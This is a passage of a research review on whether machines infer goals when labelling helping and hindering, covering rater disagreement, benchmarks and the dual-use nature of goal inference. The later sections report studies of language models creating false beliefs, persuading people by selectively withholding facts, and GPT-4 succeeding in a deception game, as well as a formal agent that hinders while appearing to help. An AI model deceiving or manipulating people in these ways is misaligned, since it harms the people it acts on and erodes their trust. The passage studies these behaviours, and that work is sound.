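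*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 image, video and language models with human ratings of 250 three-second clips. Raters judged physical features, such as the size of the scene and the distance between people. They also judged whether the people were acting together or communicating, and how pleasant and intense the scene was. For each model, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from the model's internal activity on 200 clips, then tested it on the other 50.

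Many vision models predicted people's ratings of scene size about as well as the agreement between raters allowed, but they did much worse on the social ratings. Language models predicted the social ratings best, working only from captions that people had written for the videos.

That result is less surprising than it sounds, because a person who writes a caption has already interpreted the scene and may well have written that two people are talking or working together. The language model then only has to extract that interpretation from the caption, not work it out from the video. Most of the models were also older image classifiers and sentence encoders, and none of the ratings was about helping or hindering, so the study doesn't show how current general-purpose models would judge a hill show.

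Much simpler information can replace both kinds of model for some of these ratings. Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used the same 250 clips and estimated the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body. These positions predicted people's ratings better than the average vision model did, but the difference was statistically significant only for whether the two people were facing each other. Qin and Isik then reduced the 270 coordinates to 12 numbers giving the position and direction of each person's head, and these predicted the ratings about as well as the full set.

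The researchers averaged these numbers over each clip, so the averages contain no information about how anyone moved. When Qin and Isik added them to 351 existing vision models, 322 still became better at predicting whether people would judge that the two were communicating. Another study, *Relational gaze information predicts human behavior and neural responses to complex social scenes*, found that a simple network trained only on gaze direction could match people's ratings of social features.

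Geometry predicts whether people are communicating, probably because people who talk to each other usually stand close and face each other. It is less likely to predict whether one is helping the other, because a person can face someone while handing over a ladder or while taking it away. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions will require more than these features. The social label that researchers choose therefore affects how much agreement with people can show, and a machine could agree closely with people on "communicating" without understanding goals.

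### Training models to agree with people

Some researchers now use people's judgments to train vision models as well as to test them. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) gathered 49,484 judgments from 245 people, who viewed sets of three clips from the same collection and picked the odd one out. They then adjusted less than 2% of the settings in several video and image models so that clips people grouped together would be close together in the models' internal representations.

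Part of the training uses this penalty:

penalty = max(0, distance between the paired clips − distance to the odd one out + 0.2)

Suppose a model puts the two paired clips 0.5 apart and the odd one out 0.6 from one of them. The penalty is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so training pushes the odd clip further away. The penalty disappears once the odd clip is at least 0.2 further away than the paired one. Another part of the training adjusts larger groups of clips so that their overall pattern of distances better matches the pattern in people's judgments.

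Garcia and Isik tested how much of the variation in people's similarity judgments each model could explain on 50 clips left out of the training. A version of V-JEPA 2.1, a model that learns by predicting parts of videos, explained 5.8% before training and 16.5% afterwards. The related model V-JEPA 2 reached 17.2%, and the best language model given captions explained 13.4%. These figures look low because the judgments are noisy. Even one half of the human data explained only 21.3% of the variation in the other half, after adjustment for sample size.

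The models improved on clips they hadn't seen, so they didn't just memorise the training clips. Garcia and Isik also report that the learning carried over to abstract animations without further training. The models had evidently learned something general about how people sort social scenes. But people sort scenes by many features, including how intense or pleasant they are, and the training never required the models to label anyone's goals.

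Training a model to agree with people makes its agreement weaker evidence that it reasons as they do. In the imaginary test of 100 clips, a match on a conflicting clip favoured goal inference by a factor of 19 (0.95/0.05). Suppose that training on people's answers teaches the cue-following model enough extra cues to match them on 60% of conflicting clips instead of 5%. The factor falls to 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so five matches would be needed to shift the odds by a factor of about 10.

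This applies to SocialGNN too, since Malik and Isik trained it on people's ratings. Such training can still be worthwhile, because a robot that works with people may be more useful if it classifies social scenes roughly as they do. But testing whether a trained model infers goals requires clips on which the cues it could have learned from people lead to the wrong answer.

### Looking in the same places

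A network's answers alone don't show how it reached them, so some researchers have also studied where networks look. In *Exploring Human-Model Alignment in Visual Social Attention*, Schiatti, Vallarino and colleagues (2025) recorded people's gaze while they classified videos as helping or hindering, then compared it with maps of where several networks attended during the same task. More accurate networks tended to attend more as people did, though the researchers say only that accuracy and humanlike attention may be correlated. Networks whose attention was closer to people's weren't always more accurate.

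V-JEPA 2 was more accurate than two other video models, TimeSformer and ViViT, at classifying clips of two agents helping, hindering or ignoring each other in a simulated world. But its attention matched people's gaze less closely than theirs did, and no better than that of older image networks, sometimes worse.

Similar attention would be weak evidence of similar reasoning even if it always accompanied accuracy, because attention shows which information a model may be using but not how the model uses it. Anyone who watches a hill show will look mostly at the Climber and whoever is pushing it, because little else is happening. Viewers will look there whether they are wondering what the Climber wants or only checking whether it is moving up or down.

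A difference in attention between people and networks is also weak evidence. People see clearly only near the centre of their gaze and have to move their eyes, while a network can process a whole frame at once. The maps of a network's attention are estimates, and different methods of making them suit different networks.

Attention maps are more useful for catching bad shortcuts. If a network classifies a clip as helping while attending mainly to the background, it has probably learned something accidental about the videos. But training can correct this without teaching a network to infer goals. Garcia and Isik found that after training on odd-one-out judgments, their models attended less to the surroundings and more to faces, gaze and interacting bodies. *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026) describes a similar shift,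 based on a qualitative look at the attention maps. Human-like attention can thus be a by-product of training a model to agree with people, in which case it adds little evidence beyond the agreement itself.

### Brain activity during PHASE clips

Brain scans offer another way to compare processes. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned 25 adults while they watched 50 PHASE clips and paid attention to how the agents related to each other. The researchers expected SocialGNN to match activity in a region that responds to the sight of people interacting, and SIMPLE to match activity in a region involved in thinking about beliefs. They tested whether clips that each model treated as similar also produced similar brain activity.

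Both models matched activity in both regions on the right side of the brain, and each explained some activity that the other didn't. A network like SocialGNN but without the graph matched neither region. When Malik and colleagues divided each clip into two-second periods, SocialGNN's match rose early and then fell, while SIMPLE's grew as the clip went on. This difference was clear in the region that responds to interactions but not quite significant in the other. People may first recognise the kind of interaction from what they see and then work out the goals behind it, although this analysis was exploratory.

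The study is some of the most direct evidence about process, but it supports SIMPLE's answers more than its method. The match came from the probabilities SIMPLE assigned to the labels friendly, neutral and adversarial. The match was significantly worse when the researchers used the distances between SIMPLE's simulated paths and the real ones, which are closer to how it reaches those answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that the distances probably represented SIMPLE's process poorly. It is also possible that people don't simulate the agents' paths the way SIMPLE does.

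They had also chosen the 50 clips partly because both models agreed well with people's ratings of them. Those ratings also matched activity in the two regions. Each model may therefore match the brain activity partly because it gives the same answers as people, but the scans were supposed to provide evidence beyond that agreement.

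## What people mean when they say help or hinder

Agreement scores take human labels as given, but people who use the same label may be answering different questions. A child who joins a parent on a shopping trip may intend to help but make the trip longer. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, use this example to separate intending to help from actually helping. Inverse planning can recover the child's intention, but finding out whether the child helped requires comparing the trip with a counterfactual, meaning how it would have gone if the parent had shopped alone.

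### Intention and difference made

In Wu and colleagues' animations, an agent called Red has a limited number of moves to reach a star. Another agent, Blue, wants to help or hinder Red. Blue can move a box once, and Red can't move any.

Their model first infers Blue's intention by inverse planning, much as the maze program did. It then removes Blue from the scene and simulates Red's attempt 1,000 times, with some randomness in Red's choices. If Red reached the star in the animation but fails in 800 of the simulations, the model puts the probability that Blue made the difference at 0.8.

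The first experiment had 200 participants in four groups of 50, who watched the same 30 animations. One group rated what Blue intended, on a slider from "definitely hinder" to "definitely help". Another rated the counterfactual, whether Red would have succeeded without Blue. A third rated how much effort Blue made, and the fourth rated how responsible Blue was for Red's success or failure. The model's answers correlated with people's at 0.93 for intention and 0.97 for the counterfactual.

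The second experiment had 150 participants in three groups and used 24 animations in which the agents reasoned about each other. Red tried to work out what Blue wanted, and Blue could take advantage of this, sometimes by hindering while appearing to help. The correlations were 0.94 for intention and 0.88 for the counterfactual.

Wu and colleagues then tried to predict the responsibility ratings from the other groups' average answers, and compared these predictions with those of a heuristic based on visible features, such as how many steps each agent took.

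| Correlation with people's ratings of Blue's responsibility | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Effort and difference made | 0.74 | Not tested |
| Visible features | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The combination did best in both experiments. In the first, it was only slightly ahead of intention alone, but the advantage held when the researchers tested the models on answers left out of the fitting. The comparison with the heuristic based on visible features is less fair than it looks, because the combination takes people's own judgments as input and the heuristic doesn't.

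The third experiment tested how knowing two agents' history affects blame. One hundred participants judged 12 rounds in which Red failed, and half of them had also seen the same pair play an earlier round. In six of the pairs, Blue helped both times, but Red ignored the help in the second round and took a different route. In the other six, Blue blocked Red the same way both times. People who had seen the earlier round held Red more responsible for its failure (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0) and Blue less (49.9, against 59.5).

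Blue's intention and the difference Blue made again predicted how responsible people held Blue, with a correlation of 0.98. For Red, the researchers simulated what would have happened if Red had learned from the first round, and the results correlated with people's judgments of Red's responsibility at 0.79. The model's inferences about Blue's intention correlated with people's at 0.88. People who had watched Blue block Red twice were more divided about Blue's intention than people who had seen only one block, which puzzled the researchers.

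The researchers didn't ask the 350 participants in the first two experiments whether Blue had helped or hindered. They asked the 100 in the third whether Blue was a helper or a hinderer, but treated the answers as judgments of Blue's intention. Wu and colleagues' account of what it takes to actually help therefore rests on judgments of responsibility, which may follow somewhat different rules from judgments of helping. A person might say a passer-by helped a little and still not hold her responsible for the result.

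### A Hinderer that fails

Suppose Red has ten moves and the star is six moves away along a corridor. Blue pushes a box into the corridor, so Red takes a detour and reaches the star on its ninth move. Blue was plainly trying to hinder, since a Helper would have left the box alone. But Red would have reached the star without Blue too, so Blue didn't affect whether Red succeeded. A viewer should therefore answer yes to "Was Blue trying to hinder?" and no to "Did Blue stop Red?" "Did Blue hinder Red?" is harder to answer, because it depends on whether the viewer is thinking of Red's arrival or the three-move delay.

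The same split occurs with "help". If Blue clears a box from a corridor, but Red could easily have walked around it in time, Blue was trying to help but didn't change the result. Blue could also help without trying to, for example by pushing a box into one corridor to block Red and accidentally opening a shorter one. The first two experiments included no case designed to make Blue's plan backfire like this, so they don't show how people would label one.

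The formula fitted to the first experiment shows how much each part counted:

responsibility = 2.68 + 0.69 × intention + 0.25 × difference made

Here "intention" is how sure people are that Blue intended the result, and "difference made" is how sure they are that the result would have been different without Blue. If a confident yes counts as 90 and a confident no as 10, the formula gives the following predictions.

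| What Blue tries to do | What happens to Red | Did Blue change the result? | Predicted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Succeeds | Yes | 87 |
| Help | Succeeds | No | 67 |
| Hinder | Succeeds | No | 12 |
| Hinder | Fails | Yes | 87 |
| Hinder | Fails | No | 67 |
| Help | Fails | No | 12 |

A Helper that wasn't needed gets 45 instead of 67 with the weights from the second experiment. People evidently care more about the difference an agent made in some scenes than in others, so no single formula translates intention and effect into responsibility.

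A tester may credit a machine with knowing what an agent achieved when the machine has only agreed with people about what the agent intended. In the first experiment, Blue's intention was clear by design in 24 of the 30 animations. Without Blue, the result would have been the same in 12 of those and different in 9, and in the other 3 Red would have reached the star with no time to spare. A machine that identified every intention would answer "helping" or "hindering" for all 24. If a tester took those answers to mean that Blue had changed the result, the tester would be wrong in 12 to 15 cases.

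Most of the tests described so far are about intention. Participants in the maze study chose which goal Large had, and the relation labels in PHASE follow from the goals the designers gave the agents. A high score on either is evidence that a machine recognises attempts to help or hinder, but not that it can tell whether those attempts made a difference.

In the hill show, intention and effect are hard to separate. The Climber has already failed twice when the Hinderer arrives, so it might well have failed a third time without being pushed. By a strict counterfactual test, then, the Hinderer may have hindered nobody. Few adults would describe the scene that way, which suggests that most adults label it by what the Hinderer is trying to do.

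### People who see different things

The averages in Wu and colleagues' experiments hide differences between people. In the first experiment, a combination of Blue's intention and the difference Blue made best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. In the second, the combination best described only 14 people, while the difference alone best described about 20 and intention alone about 15. Averaging the ratings of people who each attend mainly to one consideration can produce what looks like the judgment of someone who weighs both. Some of these classifications are probably wrong, because each person gave only 24 ratings, but a model that fits the average needn't fit many of the individuals.

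Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception* that the usual animations hide such differences. Experimenters make a small number of clips by hand, design them to be obviously social or obviously not, and mark viewers right or wrong against a label chosen in advance. When nearly everyone gets nearly every clip right, the results can't show how people differ. Their examples of research that uses such labels include the 2007 infant study and the 2009 maze study.

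The researchers generated their own clips with a program that varied one feature of the movement in seven steps. In one task, one dot pursued another, more directly in some clips than in others, and people rated the pair from "moving independently" to "chasing". In the other, two dots charged at each other at a speed that varied between clips, and people rated them from "playing" to "fighting". The researchers told everyone that the dots were children in a park, and they treated no answer as wrong.

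On average, people saw more chasing when the pursuit was more direct and more fighting when the dots moved faster. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's ratings across the steps. Some people needed a much more direct pursuit than others before they called it a chase.

To test whether these differences lasted, the researchers invited people back and showed them new clips. Of the 312 people who did the chasing task, 240 returned after about ten weeks. Of the 319 who judged playing and fighting, 269 returned after about five weeks. A person's curve from one session generally predicted their ratings in the other session better than a curve based on everyone else did. The advantage was clear for chasing, but for playing and fighting, one of the two comparisons narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

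So at least part of the disagreement was stable rather than random error. But it may not all come from differences in what people saw, because ratings also reflect how people decide to answer, as Varrier and colleagues acknowledge. In a further experiment with 279 people who did both tasks, those who used more of the scale for chasing also tended to use more of it for fighting (r = 0.44). Some people may be more willing to move a slider to the end.

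The clips were meant to be ambiguous, and none showed helping or hindering, so we can't tell from the study how much people differ over a hill show. It does show that people's labels can follow a simple cue. Whether people said two dots were playing or fighting depended largely on the dots' speed, and a cue-based model that measured speed would match the average rating well. People may still have been considering intentions, since speed may have been the best evidence of intention available. But matching people's ratings of these clips would show very little about whether a machine can infer a goal.

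People also disagree when they have more answers to choose from. *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025) used 27 short animations of two triangles. People had made the animations by moving the triangles on a touchscreen to act out 27 words, such as "hug", "bother" and "escape". When 114 students chose the word from this list that best described each animation, they gave several different answers for most of the animations.

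Some of this scatter comes from the list, since a triangle that follows another may also be accompanying it. But the intended words were also a poor guide to how people grouped the animations. Another 70 students saw the animations three at a time and picked the odd one out. Their judgments correlated at only 0.14 with the similarity in meaning between the intended words, and at 0.41 with the similarity between the verbs that a separate group of 39 people had used in their own descriptions. If the researchers had scored viewers against the animators' intentions, as one might with Heider and Simmel's film, they would have marked many reasonable answers wrong.

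Yun and Lu also gave the task to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its choices were concentrated on fewer words than people's. It often chose "follow" and "avoid", which were also common human answers, so it could match many popular answers while missing the variety in people's choices.

### The relationship a viewer assumes

Two viewers can reason the same way and still disagree because they assume different things about the agents. Chen and colleagues, whose model treats sharing food as a sign of intimacy, also tested the reverse inference. They told people how formal or intimate two characters' relationship was and asked how much the pair wanted the food. In one experiment with 481 participants, people took sharing a burrito bite for bite as stronger evidence that the pair wanted it when their relationship was formal, since they had to put up with more awkwardness to get it. People took declining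 to share as stronger evidence that the pair didn't want the food when the two were close.

In a second experiment, 237 people also judged how hard it would have been to share the food more hygienically. When two people with a formal relationship ate from the same burrito, participants tended to conclude that a knife was hard to get. Across both experiments, the full model's predictions correlated with people's judgments at 0.991. A standard inverse planning model, which does not represent the relationship, made almost the same predictions whether or not the characters were close.

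These were written stories set in the United States, and nobody in them helped or hindered anyone. The same logic applies to animated shapes, because most clips don't show how the agents are related, so viewers have to assume a relationship. A Helper would give the barely needed push with a probability of 0.45, and a Hinderer with a probability of 0.35. A viewer who assumes the agents are friends, and starts out 80% sure that any interference is meant kindly, should end up 84% sure that the push was help. A viewer who assumes they are rivals, and starts at 20%, should end at 24%, so the two viewers choose opposite labels for the same clip even though they apply the same rule.

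Clearer evidence largely removes the disagreement. When an agent clears a boulder blocking another agent's only path to the flower, the probabilities are about 0.83 and 0.08. The viewer who expects friendship should be 98% sure that the agent is helping, and the viewer who expects rivalry should be 72% sure, so both answer "helping".

### What a majority label discards

Many tests reduce people's answers to the most common label. Suppose 19 of 20 people say "helping" for one clip and 11 of 20 say it for another, so the majority label for both is "helping". One model gives "helping" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, which match the split in people's answers. Another gives 0.95 for both. Both models score 100%, though only the first model's probabilities show that the second clip is nearly a toss-up. People match the majority labels only 75% of the time on average, so both models would also appear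 better than people at judging what people think.

For PHASE, for example, Ying and colleagues had 130 people describe the 100 test clips using 23 kinds of interaction. Every kind was chosen by at least one person for at least one clip, but only 18 were chosen by a majority for any single clip.

*Rethinking Ground Truth*, a study of how people's labels vary in tests of models that handle images and text, warns that models trained and tested on combined labels may learn to reproduce the majority's view. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) and *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* both recommend comparing a model with the whole distribution of answers. One measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

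divergence = sum over labels of (people's share) × ln(people's share / model's probability)

The divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match people's shares exactly, and it grows as the two move apart. For the clip that split people 11 to 9, the model that says 0.55 has a divergence of 0, and the one that says 0.95 has a divergence of 0.69. Both models get the same accuracy score on this clip because both favor the majority label, but a tester who also reported divergence would see the difference between them.

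Labels that researchers write themselves can be worse than majority labels. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* describes a check of nine existing tests of social and common-sense reasoning, in which 117 people answered a sample of 30 questions from each. Their answers matched the official ones only 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched 45% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would. The official label for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.

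Some differences between raters shouldn't be preserved, though, because people misread questions and click the wrong button. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates what raters believe is the right answer from how reliably they express it. In *CoMMET* (2026), a test of theory of mind with pictures and text, eight adult volunteers gave more varied answers than language models did, but some of that variety came from careless mistakes and overlooked clues. A machine shouldn't get credit for imitating those errors. Asking the same people again, as Varrier and colleagues did, is one way to tell lasting differences from slips.

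Raters can also disagree because the clip or the question is ambiguous, as *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* points out. If a clip stops before Blue's plan is clear, raters should be uncertain, and so should a good model. If half the raters take "is it helping?" to be about intention and half about effect, each may be quite certain, and the split doesn't show how hard the clip is. Both cases can produce a 50–50 split, so the distribution alone can't distinguish them. Testers can avoid the second kind of split by asking about intention and effect separately, as Wu and colleagues did.

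It isn't clear how well current models can reproduce human disagreement. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites research in which labels from language models partly matched the pattern of human disagreement. In *CAREBench* (2026), which covers how people appraise emotional situations, models were close to random at identifying where people would disagree most. Neither result is about judgments of helping. A paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which a model is given one person's past writing and must predict that person's judgment instead of the consensus. If each person's way of seeing moving shapes is as stable as Varrier and colleagues found, researchers could build a version of this test with animations.

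### How rater consistency limits a score

Even a perfect model can't match people's average ratings exactly, because averages from a limited number of raters contain some noise. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the reliability of the full set of ratings, which the Spearman–Brown formula estimates from the split-half correlation. If the split-half correlation is 0.50, the reliability is 0.67 and the limit is 0.82. If it is 0.96, as it was for relations in PHASE, the limit is 0.99. A model that scores 0.80 is therefore close to the limit in the first case but has clear room for improvement in the second.

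However, the split-half correlation can be high even when people disagree with one another. Suppose 60% of people would say "helping" for half the clips and 40% would say it for the rest. With ten raters in each half of the sample, the split-half correlation would be about 0.29. With a thousand in each half, it would be about 0.98. The extra raters make the averages more stable, but 40% of people still disagree with the majority on every clip. Testers should report how many raters they had and how the answers were divided, since a correlation close to the limit may mean only that a model predicts the average answer of people who disagree.

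### The case for clear clips

A defender of the usual method can reply that well-designed clips do produce consensus. PHASE reached its split-half figure of 0.96 with only 20 raters per clip, which would be very unlikely if people were deeply divided. A test of whether a machine can infer a goal at all should also begin with scenes where people are sure what the goal is, because a wrong answer then counts clearly against the machine.

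Clips that are clear to people can still be hard for a machine. People classified most of the tug-of-war clips correctly, while SocialGNN got the relation wrong in all of them.

Dropping the items on which raters disagree makes a test less realistic, because everyday help is often ambiguous. A colleague may rewrite someone's report without being asked, or a parent may finish a puzzle that a child was enjoying. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* objects to the practice because people regularly have to act in situations like these. If a tester starts with 100 clips, finds 95% agreement on 60 of them and 60% agreement on the other 40, and keeps only the first group, the reported human agreement rises from 81% to 95%. The machine's score then describes only the clips that remain, but a reader may easily take it to describe social judgment in general.

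Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that people become less certain as scenes become more lifelike. When the agents began to reason about each other, people's ratings moved closer to the midpoint of the scale, by about 2 points out of 100 for intention and about 7 for what would have happened without Blue. The scenes were still simple, with two shapes on a grid and one box to move, and the instructions had already told people that Blue could help or hinder.

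## Why the same inference serves helping and obstruction

Suppose a machine works out what agents want and uses this to label helping and hindering as people do. Its testers would know that it can infer goals, but not whether it would use that ability to help or to obstruct.

In Ullman and colleagues' maze program, a Helper and a Hinderer use the same estimate of how well Small will do. They differ only in that the Helper gives this estimate a positive weight and the Hinderer gives it a negative one. Wu and colleagues build their Blue agent in the same way.

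An inverse planning program recognises hindering by working out what a Hinderer would do, so it can also plan how to hinder. A neural network trained only to label clips may not be able to plan anything.

### Two doors

Suppose B wants either the flower or the tree, and each is behind its own door. In one version both doors are closed, and A, a Helper, can open one of them. In the other version both doors are open, and A, a Hinderer, can close one. A succeeds in either version by picking the door B needs.

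| A's confidence about B's goal | Helper succeeds | Hinderer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 90% |

Raising A's confidence from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the chance of success by 0.4 in both versions, if A is right as often as its confidence implies. The information is also equally valuable to both when acting lowers A's utility. If reaching the goal is worth 1 to B, A's weight is +1 or −1, and moving a door lowers A's utility by 0.6, then acting at a confidence of 0.5 gives A a net gain of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so neither a Helper nor a Hinderer would act. At a confidence of 0.9, the net gain is 0.3, so both would act.

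This is the dual-use argument in its simplest form. It is sound for these doors, but the layout was chosen to be symmetrical.

### Programs that infer goals to help or to block

Researchers have built systems for both purposes. Watch-And-Help, a test set in simulated homes, has an assistant watch a humanlike agent do a household task once, infer the goal, and then help the agent reach the same goal in a different home. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that also uses instructions. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, acts on it, and sometimes says part of it aloud. For each possible goal, it calculates how likely the person's actions and words would be, using a language model to estimate this for the words. It then takes the action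 that leaves the least expected effort to reach the goal, averaged over the goals that remain possible.

This lets CLIPS follow vague instructions. If someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", CLIPS should fetch three of each. CLIPS counts only the person's actions as evidence of their goal. Otherwise, if it had stood still so far, it might take its own inaction as evidence that the goal requires no help, a mistake an outside observer wouldn't make. On 55 problems in two simulated worlds, CLIPS inferred goals more accurately and helped more efficiently than GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, and its judgments were close to those of human raters.

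CLIPS would become a Hinderer if it chose the action with the highest expected cost, and its inference wouldn't need to change. But once the person noticed that it was blocking them, they would probably stop giving it instructions, which are its best source of information. It would then usually have to work out what they want from their behaviour, whereas a Helper could ask.

Counterplanning uses goal inference to stop an opponent. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of police trying to catch a fugitive who may leave a city by bus, train or plane. The program infers which goals best fit the fugitive's moves so far. It then looks for landmarks, conditions that every plan for reaching a goal must satisfy at some point, and plans how to make one of them impossible.

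In the example, the fugitive's first step makes the airport an unlikely destination. The program still can't determine whether the fugitive is heading for the bus or the train, but every route to either station crosses the same square, so the police car blocks that square.

An earlier version of the program did nothing until it found such a landmark. The new version starts moving at once towards a position close to many possible landmarks. Pozanco and colleagues tested both on 100 random problems in each of four settings. The share of opponents stopped rose from about 30% to 50% in the police setting, and from about 30% to 70% in a setting where the program paints blocks so that a robot arm can't stack them into words.

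These figures probably overstate how easy obstruction is. The program has a list of goals that always includes the true one, sees everything the opponent does, and never faces an opponent that repairs the damage or changes its plan.

### Whether knowledge helps both equally

The shared square shows that obstruction can require less knowledge than the two-door example suggests. The difference between what the Helper and the Hinderer must know grows when a plan has several steps that all have to succeed. Suppose B must pass four points, using one of two doors at each, and cannot switch doors. A must choose one door at each point in advance. The Helper has to guess B's door correctly at all four points, while the Hinderer has to do so at only one.

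| Confidence at each point | Helper succeeds | Hinderer succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 99.99% |

The Hinderer needs to know very little, since crude obstruction often works without goal inference. Better inference therefore adds about 60 percentage points to the Helper's chance of success but only 6 to the Hinderer's. This difference is relevant to the worry that goal inference will make machines better at obstruction.

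The asymmetry reverses when B has several routes to the same goal and can see which are open. If four routes lead to the flower, the Helper needs to open only one, but the Hinderer has to close all four. A Hinderer that can close only one will fail even if it knows exactly what B wants.

Obstruction also takes more knowledge when the Hinderer has fewer moves. With plenty of time it can block everything, but with a single move it has to find the step that matters. Covert obstruction is harder still, because the Hinderer must also consider what others will notice and how they will explain it.

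*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how hard it is to hide things. Language models were given control of a simulated building and asked to make characters believe certain things by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, without talking to them. A model only has to let a character see something true to make her believe it, but to make her believe something false, it must also keep her from seeing what would correct her.

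Six models and 40 people attempted these tasks, and both groups did worse when the target belief was false. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high on false-belief tasks as on true-belief tasks, a difference that would lower a 90% success rate, for example, to 60%. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of all tasks and was the only model to outperform people.

Slater and colleagues call the gap a positive sign for AI safety. It is a modest one, because the harder task may still be easy enough for models to do, and newer models have since replaced all six. A false belief can also be harmless, such as one created to keep a party a surprise.

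### Helping and hindering without inferring a goal

The two doors also suggest a way to help without knowing what B wants, which is to open both. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed assistants that increase a person's control over the surroundings instead of inferring a goal, because inference goes wrong when there are many possible goals or nobody can list them. They measure control by empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. When every action has a certain result, the most empowerment a person can have is simple to calculate:

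empowerment = log₂(number of different outcomes the person can bring about)

If both doors are closed, B can only stay put, so B's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. With one door open it is log₂ 2 = 1, and with both open it is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. An assistant that maximises empowerment will open both doors if it can. If it can open only one, either door gives B an empowerment of 1, so the assistant has no reason to prefer the one B needs and will be right half the time. It avoids the risk of a wrong inference but loses the 0.4 that a good inference would have added.

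*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) tries to recover some of that loss. More options don't necessarily include the one a person wants, so the paper measures the influence of the actions people actually take. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps people write code. They trained it to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

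The method finds that point by multiplying the probabilities that another language model gives to each successive piece of text. If these are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the cutoff is 0.5, the assistant learns to suggest the first three pieces, because the product is 0.77 after the third and 0.23 after the fourth. Participants in an 18-person study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an assistant can be useful without determining what its user is trying to build.

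The assistant has to predict what the user will write next. That text is predictable when most of the programs the user might be writing would continue in the same way. The assistant therefore completes a step that the user's likely goals share, much as the counterplanner blocks such a step.

Narrowing someone's options hinders them in the same way. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) builds on an earlier computer game companion that acted to increase the player's empowerment. Reversing the sign produced an enemy that increased its own empowerment and decreased the player's. The enemy treats the player's moves as random and doesn't infer a goal. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe its behaviour but don't measure how well it works. Still, the design shows that the sign-change argument doesn't depend on theory of mind, so a machine could fail every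 test of goal inference and still be good at getting in people's way.

### A Hinderer that looks helpful

Wu and colleagues' second experiment included a Blue agent that hinders Red while trying to appear helpful. This agent has two weights. Its social goal is the weight on Red's reward, as in the maze program, and its presentational goal is the weight on what Red believes Blue's social goal to be. When the social goal is negative and the presentational goal is positive, Blue does best if Red fails while believing that Blue is trying to help.

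In one animation, Blue walks to a box and picks it up as if to clear the way, but then leaves it where it was. Red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue never changed the layout, so it hindered Red only through Red's beliefs. Open obstruction requires Blue to represent Red's goal, but this plan also requires it to represent Red's beliefs about Blue.

Participants generally recognised that Blue meant to hinder, and many remarked on the pretence. This gives only limited reassurance that people would spot real deception, because the instructions had told participants that Blue might hinder, and they saw how each attempt ended. Someone who stopped the clip when Blue picked up the box could reasonably have answered "helping". The agent is a formal idea, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that any deployed machine has these two weights.

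### Whether better inference makes models more persuasive

With language models, researchers can test the connection between inference and influence more directly. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes two early results. Given a story in which a burglar asks where an expensive item is, GPT-4 consistently suggested pointing to the wrong room. Obstruction can be the right thing to do, as it is here. In a game called Hoodwinked, killers played by GPT-4 got away with killing more often than those played by smaller models. This is weak evidence about theory of mind, because GPT-4 was better than the smaller models at most things.

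*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, in which a persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew all the effects of each proposal, but the target knew only some. The target would choose the persuader's favourite if it learned two particular facts, but would choose a different proposal if it knew everything. To win, the persuader therefore had to reveal some facts and withhold others, depending on what the target already knew and valued.

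The persuaders were people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In half the conditions they could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half they had to ask or infer this. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person with their own values.

| Share of targets persuaded | o3, states hidden | o3, states shown | People, states hidden | People, states shown |
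|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

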